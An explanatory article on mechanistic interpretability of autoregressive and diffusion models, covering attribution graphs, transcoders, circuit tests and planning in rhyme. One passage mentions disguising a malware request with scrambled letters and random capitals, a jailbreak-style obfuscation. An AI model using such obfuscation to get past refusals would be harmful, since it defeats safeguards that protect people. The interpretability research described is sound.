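# How diffusion and autoregressive models produce their outputs: mechanistic accounts and how they are tested

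## What has to be explained when a model generates text or an image?

A generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data such as text or images, so that people can draw new examples from it. The two main kinds are autoregressive models and diffusion models. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a finished output remains. Most chatbots are autoregressive and most image generators use diffusion, though researchers have also built diffusion models for text and autoregressive models for images.

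Anyone with a copy of the weights can recompute every intermediate number in either kind of model. How the model produces a particular sentence or picture is still a research question. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that works on this question, tries to describe the representations and computations inside trained networks. Following one full pass through each kind of model is the easiest way to see what such a description has to cover.

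### A language model, one token at a time

The probabilities of all possible texts must sum to one, and no computer can carry out a sum over that many texts. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, treat this normalization as the central obstacle that the various families of generative model get around in different ways. Autoregressive models get around it with the chain rule of probability:

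p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The chain rule holds exactly for any distribution over sequences, but the network only estimates each factor. Each factor is a distribution over the vocabulary, which is small enough to normalize by summing over every token. Generation is slow because the model must produce the tokens in order.

Suppose a language model is given the text "a red cube to the left of a blue" and the next token will be "sphere". Nearly all current language models use a transformer to estimate the probability of each possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer's parts in order. First the model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of learned numbers. In Gaperon, the open model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take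 a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream.

Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, and at position i a head compares a query, computed from the vector at i, with keys computed from the vectors at i and all earlier positions. A softmax turns the matches into weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and the head adds a weighted sum to the stream:

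head output at i = Σⱼ≤ᵢ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W

The attention weights determine which positions the head draws on, and the learned matrix W determines what it copies from them. A head at "blue", the last position, could put most of its weight on "cube" and so copy over the information that the phrase has already named a solid. The formula allows this, but whether a given model does it has to be tested.

The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the neuron activations, and multiplies those by another matrix. In one common interpretation, which Ferrando and colleagues report, each neuron detects a pattern and has its own vector, and the MLP adds more of that vector to the stream when the pattern matches better.

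After the last layer only the final position counts for the next token. Attention runs backwards only, so this is the one position with access to the whole prompt. A linear map, the unembedding, converts its vector into one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 3 for "sphere", 2 for "cube" and 0 for "of", their probabilities would be 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. A sampling rule then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again.

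Interpretability researchers can compute each component's direct contribution to each logit separately, because the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the heads and MLPs added, and the unembedding is linear. This calculation is exact only if one treats the rescaling that transformers apply before each block (layer normalization) as a constant. It also leaves out indirect contributions. A late head works on a stream that earlier heads have already changed, so information also travels along paths through several components. Ferrando and colleagues show this in a toy model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, where four paths lead from input to output: one that bypasses both heads, one through each head alone, and one through both. Each further layer doubles the number of paths, so a 32-layer version would have more than four billion.

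### An image model, one denoising step at a time

Diffusion models handle the normalization problem differently, by computing the gradient of an image's log density rather than the density itself. The normalizing constant drops out of that gradient.

Training begins by spoiling data on purpose. Take a clean image x₀, scale it, and add Gaussian noise z:

xₜ = aₜ · x₀ + σₜ · z

The designers choose aₜ and σₜ, so the noise level is always known. At a low level the image is hardly changed, and at the highest it is almost pure noise. A network called the denoiser receives the noisy image and the noise level and estimates the clean image; training penalizes the squared error. Many implementations have it estimate the noise instead, which is equivalent because either estimate can be calculated from the other, given xₜ and the noise level. A very noisy image could have come from many clean ones,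 and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy image. A good denoiser therefore returns a blurry image when the noise level is high.

The gradient of the log density of noisy data has a name, the score, and the denoiser D supplies it directly:

∇ log pₜ(x) = (aₜ · D(x) − x) / σₜ²

Lu (2026) proves this in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*. The density of noisy images is an average of Gaussian bumps, one around each scaled clean image. The gradient of a bump at x is its height there times the vector from x to its center, divided by σₜ². Averaging these gradients and dividing by the total density replaces the individual centers with the weighted average that the denoiser estimates. Without the scaling, the score is the denoiser output minus the noisy input, divided by the noise variance, which is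 the form *Measurement Score-Based Diffusion Model* (2025) uses. For a single pixel with a noisy value of 0.9, an estimated clean value of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the score is (0.5 − 0.9) / 0.2² = −10. The negative sign means that darker values are more probable here.

To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise. It runs the denoiser, moves the picture a small step along the score, and repeats at a slightly lower noise level. The DDPM sampler adds a bit of fresh noise at every step, while the DDIM sampler takes deterministic steps, so all its randomness comes from the starting noise. With an exact score, the continuous processes behind the two would give the same distribution of pictures at every noise level. But the individual paths differ, so Lu warns against swapping one for the other in an analysis. An account of the steps that led to one picture therefore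 has to specify the sampler.

Each denoising step in a diffusion model updates the whole image and can revise what earlier steps produced, whereas a language model doesn't change a token once it has generated it. According to Lai and colleagues, denoising usually produces the overall structure first and the detail later.

### The network inside the denoiser

Many image models run this loop on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and decode it to pixels at the end. In a typical case given in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a color image of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 196,608 values, becomes a grid of 32 by 32 cells with four numbers each, or 4,096 values.

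Until about 2023, the denoiser in mainstream models was usually a U-Net, a convolutional network first built to segment medical images. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image in stages while building more abstract descriptions of it, and the second half enlarges it again. Shortcut connections carry fine detail from the first half to the second. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL both use U-Nets (*oboro*, 2025).

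The diffusion transformer replaced the U-Net. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced the design, which cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of transformer blocks. Convolutions have a built-in assumption that neighboring pixels belong together, whereas the diffusion transformer must learn spatial structure from data. Its largest version still beat all earlier U-Net diffusion models at generating images from the ImageNet collection. Many newer diffusion transformers are rectified flow models, a close relative of diffusion that learns straight paths between noise and data and needs fewer steps. The change was convenient for interpretability because diffusion and autoregressive models now both have residual streams, attention heads and MLPs, though image patches can attend to one another in all directions.

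A separate network called a text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors for the denoiser to use. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) fed these vectors into a U-Net by cross-attention. Cross-attention uses the same formula as attention in a language model, but the queries come from image positions and the keys and values from the prompt's tokens, so each region of the picture takes in a weighted mixture of the prompt's vectors. Some diffusion transformers keep this arrangement. Others use a design called MM-DiT, described in *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), which puts text and image tokens into one joint attention operation with separate weights for each. Samplers commonly strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance, which pushes each step further in the direction that the prompt shifts the prediction.

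### Three questions about one prompt

In the earlier example, the model continued "a red cube to the left of a blue" with "sphere". Someone who asks why may want to know which words of the prompt mattered, what the network did with them, or why training produced a network that does this. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, group existing methods in much the same way, by whether they score input features, internal components or training examples.

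Input-output attribution addresses the question about the words by scoring each part of the input for its contribution to the output. It does not explain the steps in between. The simplest method deletes a token and records how the output changes. If the probability of "sphere" fell from 70% to 40% without "cube", "cube" would score 30 percentage points. Other methods use gradients, or fit a simple linear model to the outputs for slight variations of the prompt. In a diffusion model, the starting noise is also an input, so scores for the words alone leave out part of what determined the image.

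A process explanation describes the intermediate representations and steps by which a model gets from input to output. An invented explanation for the example might be that a head at "blue" copies from "cube" the information that the topic is geometric solids, a later MLP combines this with the information that a noun should follow the color word, and the last layers raise the logits of solids other than cubes. Further predictions follow from this explanation. If the prompt said "dog" instead of "cube", the representation of solids should be missing. If a researcher then copied the "dog" prompt's activations at that point into the "cube" run, the model should become more likely to name an animal, even though the prompt still said "cube".

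The 30 points for "cube" would fit a different explanation equally well. Perhaps the model has no representation of solids and has learned that "sphere" often follows "cube" within a few words. Both explanations predict the same score, but they predict different results for "a red pyramid to the left of a blue".

Scores for internal components provide only part of an explanation. Zhang and colleagues argue that the three kinds of attribution rely on the same techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations) and differ mainly in what they assign scores to. They seem right about the techniques, but a ranked list of heads doesn't show what each head computes or how its output affects later heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies particular components or features, shows how they work together, predicts behavior on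 new examples, and holds up in tests where someone changes the variables it names. Such an explanation applies only to a stated behavior and a stated range of examples.

Neither a process explanation nor an input-output attribution explains why training produced a model that works that way. Methods that score training examples begin to address that question. The most direct method retrains the model without one example and compares the results, but this takes too much compute for a large model. Researchers also experiment on training itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews a study that froze chosen activations during training to find out why a particular text-copying mechanism appears so abruptly.

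### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

The weights, the sampling rule and the random numbers together reproduce a model's output exactly, but they don't fully explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that most sciences have imprecise measurements and experiments that are hard to repeat, whereas researchers can measure a model and repeat experiments on it perfectly and still not understand it. They identify what is missing using three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, which algorithm and representations it uses, and what physical machinery it runs on. The weights settle the third level, but the algorithm still has to be discovered.

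Models are hard to explain partly because their computations are so large. For the nine-word example prompt, counting one token per word, a record of Gaperon's residual stream after every layer would hold about 1.2 million numbers, not including individual heads and neurons. An explanation has to be much shorter than that and still predict what happens on other prompts. Being short isn't enough, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit, because a zip file is also short without being an explanation. The amount of detail needed depends on the use. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more detailed account than someone who wants to adjust a model's tone slightly.

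A short account of how a model works must do more than give the right outputs. Two programs can return the same sums even if one carries digits and the other looks up the answers in a table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate states closely match the model's activations layer by layer. Process explanations aim for explanatory faithfulness.

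A language model returns a probability distribution over tokens, and a separate program applies the sampling rule to choose one. In the three-token example, the weights explain the 70.5% and the 26%. If the program then writes "cube", the rest of the explanation is a random number, and studying the network won't reveal a deeper reason. The same is true when two images from one prompt differ only because their starting noise differed.

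In accounts at the level of the algorithm, a feature is a direction or learned unit in a model's activations that responds to a recognizable property, such as "geometric solid". A circuit is a subset of the model's components or features, with their connections, that researchers claim carries out a behavior. For a single input, researchers can draw the features and their contributions to one another as an attribution graph. An intervention is a change made to an internal activation during a run to see how it affects the output.

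"Feature" is the least well defined of these terms. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a leading hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Researchers therefore train additional tools to separate the features, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that these tools do not produce a unique decomposition, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

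Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Harding a stricter test for calling a pattern of activations a representation of a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, so that a simple classifier can detect the property from it. The model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that writing it into a run on an input without the property should make the model act as if the property were there. Finding "geometric solid" in the activations with a classifier shows only that the first condition is met, and testing the other two requires intervening on the activations.

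## What does a language model compute between the prompt and the next word?

Researchers worked out the first convincing process explanations for language models by hand, one attention head at a time. The simplest is the induction head, a mechanism for continuing repeated text. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in a transformer with two layers and no MLPs, where it needs one head in each layer. Given the tokens "Aunt Sally met Aunt", the mechanism predicts "Sally".

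The head in the first layer attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity to the later position. At the last position, the current token is "Aunt", so the second-layer induction head's query matches any position whose preceding token was "Aunt".

| Position | Token | What the first-layer head adds | Match with the query at position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | nothing | no |
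| 2 | Sally | "preceded by Aunt" | yes |
| 3 | met | "preceded by Sally" | no |
| 4 | Aunt | "preceded by met" | no |

The induction head therefore puts most of its attention on position 2, copies "Sally" to the last position and raises the logit for that token. The same two heads would continue a repeated pair of nonsense words, so statistics about which words usually follow "Aunt" can't explain the behavior. Sawant and Krejčí divide the work of any head into a query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends (here, position 2), and an output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what it copies from there (here, the name).

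*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) traces a longer algorithm in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Previous token heads and induction heads together produce the same signal by a second route. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) copy the signal to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads at that position attend to names in the sentence, now mostly "Mary", and copy the name to the output. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup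 name movers do little unless the ordinary name movers are ablated, in which case they take over.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the attention heads outside it with averages over similar sentences that used other names. On average, the full model gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the repeated one, and the reduced model kept 87% of that difference. That is a large share for a small part of the network, but the result covers only one sentence pattern. The circuit also includes only attention heads, and the test left the MLPs running. To explain how a model gets from Dallas to Texas, researchers also need to examine what the MLPs compute.

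### Separating features that share neurons

Single neurons are a poor unit for describing an MLP because features seem to overlap in them, which researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons can store three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, measuring the activation along the other two directions gives −0.5 each, and a threshold at zero removes these false readings. If the first two are present together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. This works well only when concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in text. Neither neuron has a single meaning, because the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts and the second's with two.

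A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as b + Dz, where b is a constant and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual training loss, averaged over many activations:

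L = ‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ · Ω(z)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes the use of many features, with λ setting the balance. Ω is often the sum of the feature activations, which also makes them all too small. Other versions learn a threshold for each feature or keep only the K largest activations.

An autoencoder describes the state of the network at one point. To connect a feature before an MLP with a feature after it, a researcher would still have to go through all the neurons in between. Researchers therefore also train transcoders, which predict the MLP's output y from its input x:

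L = ‖y − (b + D · z(x))‖² + λ · Ω(z)

Each transcoder feature detects a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed direction to the stream, so the features can replace the neurons.

Neither loss guarantees that the model uses the features the autoencoder finds. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic experiment with 128 known true features. An autoencoder that kept K features per input recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50. They also report that in several settings, autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on randomized and trained models, which suggests that those scores measure something other than what the model has learned.

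Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher is looking for. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No single feature was active on all twelve. Sometimes a narrow feature takes over some of the cases a broader one would cover, so the broader feature may respond only to, for example, US cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

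### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* combines transcoder features into an account of one prompt. The first step is to replace all the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in layer k of this transcoder takes its input from the residual stream x(k) and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) · x(k))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ≤ℓ D(k→ℓ) · a(k)

E(k) and D(k→ℓ) are the encoder and decoder matrices, a(k) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstruction of the true MLP output y(ℓ). JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The training loss is

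L = Σℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ · Σℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ(ℓ))

where Dᵢ contains everything feature i adds in any layer and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at one, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. The penalty mainly discourages having many active features.

Letting a feature contribute to several layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but if the model builds up its Copenhagen representation over several layers, the graph doesn't show this.

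The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model and ran it on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The two models agreed on the most likely next token for half of these prompts, which is too few for the replacement to explain a particular output.

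The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model and, at every layer and position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. Each difference becomes an error node in the graph. Error nodes contribute to later nodes, but they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them. This correction guarantees that the model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled letters and random capitals, error nodes made up almost all of the graph on the disguised words, and nobody could trace the source of the model's refusal.

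The next step is to freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at the values the original model computed for the prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, so each contribution is a well-defined number. A major limitation is that the graph shows what each head copied (the OV circuits) but not why it attended where it did (the QK circuits). When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text in which "Aunt Sally" appears and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt", the graph had edges from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output. Nothing in it represented the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is central to how an induction head works. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after option B but omitted the step that identified 1945 as correct.

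With everything between features linear, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the activation of s times a weight:

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t), with w(s→t) = Σℓ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · eₜ

Here dₛ(ℓ) is the direction that s adds at layer ℓ, and eₜ is the pattern that t detects. J(ℓ) describes how the residual connections and frozen heads carry a vector from layer ℓ to t. The sum runs over the layers from s up to the one before t. The edges into t add up to exactly its input, and t activates if that input exceeds its threshold. In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature has an edge of 1.2. If the other edges are 0.5 and −0.3, the total input is 1.4.

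Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the least important parts. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If M is the resulting matrix, M² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, M³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

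The program keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output logits. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behavior.

The remaining graph can still include hundreds of nodes, which researchers group by hand into supernodes. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat the three as one because only the word's first letter matters here. They tried automatic methods, but none covered all the groupings they needed.

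### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", after which the model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. The model might have found the state first and then its capital, or it might have learned from similar training sentences that "Austin" follows "capital" and "Dallas".

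The attribution graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate a group of features for Texas. None of these Texas features is specific to Dallas or Austin. One, for example, responds to text about Texan law and government. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a group of "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the two groups raise the logit for "Austin", both directly and through a group of "say Austin" features. The shortcut is an edge that runs directly from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

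Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. They chose the labels and groups before they saw the results. First they inhibited one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. The most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), both capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

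Next they ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph that goes through California. They went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with features from similar prompts about other places:

| Features in place of Texas | Strength of the added features | Most likely answer |
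|---|---|---|
| none (unchanged run) | – | Austin, 98% |
| California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The swaps are better evidence than the inhibitions. Damaging a network can lower the probability of "Austin" for many reasons, but a swap succeeds only if the model gives one particular new answer, which it did in five cases. The California features also meet the strictest of Harding's three conditions for a representation, since they made the model act as if the state were California on a prompt about Dallas. Swapping in places outside the United States required a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states. Although the swaps show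 that the Texas step can control the answer, they don't measure how much the shortcut contributes in an ordinary run.

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample because they are successes. Besides the Dallas example, these cases include planned rhymes, refusals and medical diagnoses. The tests were also somewhat lenient. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried a range of layers for each intervention and used the one with the greatest effect, and they kept the attention patterns fixed throughout. In a more systematic check, they compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of how a change spreads were reasonably good one layer later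 but got worse with each further layer.

Parallel routes like the two in the Dallas graph turned up on almost every prompt. When Haiku completes "36+59=", one path works out the last digit, and two others estimate the size of the sum with different precision. The last-digit path goes through features that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. Let u(x) be the input from the first number and v(y) the input from the second. Then

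[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

A feature that adds a contribution from each digit and activates above a threshold can't recognize "the sum is 5" in a single step. The sums 1+4 and 2+3 use the same digits as 1+3 and 2+4, so a feature that is active for both of the first two must also be active for at least one of the others. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit but gave the last digit of 9+9. The pattern isn't exact, because suppressing the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6+6.

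### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Training a cross-layer transcoder is expensive, and it leaves error nodes behind. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether researchers need one at all. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the score m is the difference between the two logits. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and computed

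faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit scores 1. Ablating the circuit instead and keeping the rest of the model should give 0 under the same formula, a property called completeness.

About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, matching sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons favored autoencoders for two reasons. They described the MLP by its output vector instead of its neurons' activations, which made circuits about 100 times larger, and they used a noisier method to estimate each neuron's contribution. The replacement method, RelP, treats the nonlinear parts of the network as constants for a given input, much as an attribution graph does, and needs one backward pass where the older method used ten.

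This does not necessarily contradict *Circuit Tracing*, where transcoders beat neurons on every measure, because the two studies used different models, measures and ways of selecting neurons. Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were, and Arora and colleagues by their estimated effect on the answer. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task with templated sentences, and a small circuit can still contain neurons with several meanings. The Dallas problem is a harder test. On a set of similar questions, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that map a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. The two-step route therefore appears in a second model with a different unit of analysis, so it is less likely to be a product of the transcoder. Frozen attention is still a weakness, because RelP also does not explain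 how the attention patterns form.

Labeling and grouping by hand is another bottleneck. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work for neuron circuits. For each neuron on each prompt, the program computes how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, although a person still chooses the number of groups. One language model writes a description of each group. A second model predicts the group's scores from the description alone, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores serves as the description's grade.

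On the capitals task, automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, against 0.78 for human labels. Automatic descriptions of a group's effects on the output scored 0.81, against 0.65 for human labels. For what activates the "say Austin" group, the automatic description scored clearly worse, at 0.44 against 0.67. The score measures how well a description predicts a group's inputs and effects, so a high score doesn't prove that the group is a real step in the computation. People often label a neuron from the few words around the places where it is most active. The paper casts some doubt on this practice, because in Llama the eight preceding tokens are enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

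### Representations that the model could put into words

The Texas features in the Dallas example represent something the model uses but doesn't output. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of such content, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that most brain activity is automatic and a small part becomes available to many processes at once, such as speech and deliberate reasoning.

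Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens, which takes into account the layers after the one being examined. The older logit lens skips those layers and applies the unembedding directly to a vector from a middle layer. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here measure how the model's eventual outputs change when an internal activation changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average this effect over many contexts to estimate which concepts an activation makes the model ready to express, whether or not it does. They call the resulting set of representations the J-space and locate it in a band of middle layers. According to the study, the model can report what is in the J-space, can bring a concept into it on request and keep the concept there, uses the J-space for the intermediate steps of unspoken reasoning, and passes its contents to many different later computations. Most other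 processing takes place outside the J-space.

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, whereas this study describes a general division of labor inside the model. There is still little independent evidence for it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and adds that the result does not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), mentions that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly because of their own questions, so they were not entirely independent reviewers. By definition, the lens detects content through its effect on words, so it should miss steps that have no word attached, such as the matching of positions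 in an induction head.

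## Does a language model settle what it will say before it writes it?

The Dallas graph accounts for a single next word. Rhymed verse constrains a word further ahead, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the previous line and make sense after the words in between. A model that writes one token at a time could improvise by writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan by choosing a rhyme early and writing the line to lead up to it.

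Researchers split planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, or a property such as its sound, well before writing that word, and this representation helps cause the model to write it. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and that representation may later produce "Austin". It counts as backward planning only if it also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

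### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with the words "A rhyming couplet" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph led back to the newline token between the two lines. Before the model had written any of the second line, features on the word "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with sound and meaning combining at the last word to favor "rabbit".

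To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one position at a time. The intervention affected the last word only when made at the newline.

The plan also influenced the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison and ended on "a powerful habit". They also added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In one poem, the whole line changed to suit the new ending. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

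Haiku therefore planned both forward and backward in these cases, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their transcoder lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

### Looking for plans in open models

Four later studies looked for the same behavior in models that anyone can download, and at first sight their conclusions conflict.

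*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) counts a sparse autoencoder feature as a plan for a later token if it meets two criteria while the model is predicting an earlier one. First, the feature's direction, passed through the unembedding, must rank the later token near the top. Second, subtracting the feature must change the token being predicted, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria at any word before "habit", so the model improvised the rhyme. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, where cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab") combined.

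The same model did plan in some short Python programs. To sort a list of pairs by their second element, it must write a comma after the list's name and then a sorting rule containing the number 1, which is the second element's index because Python counts from zero. A feature for "1" was already active when the model predicted the comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so it left out the rule and failed the exercise. On similar exercises, and even on successive tokens, the model switched between planning and improvising.

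A negative result under these criteria is less informative than a positive one, because a model could store a plan as a sound, such as "ends in -it", and a feature for that sound might not rank "habit" near the top.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, measured planning for sounds, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme families they collected 105 first lines, and used 85 of them to compute steering vectors:

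v(A→B) = 1.5 · (average activation for lines in family B − average activation for lines in family A)

They added this vector at a single token near the end of a new first line from rhyme family A and checked whether the second line rhymed with family B. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models, and in nearly all, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the normal rhyme does without steering.

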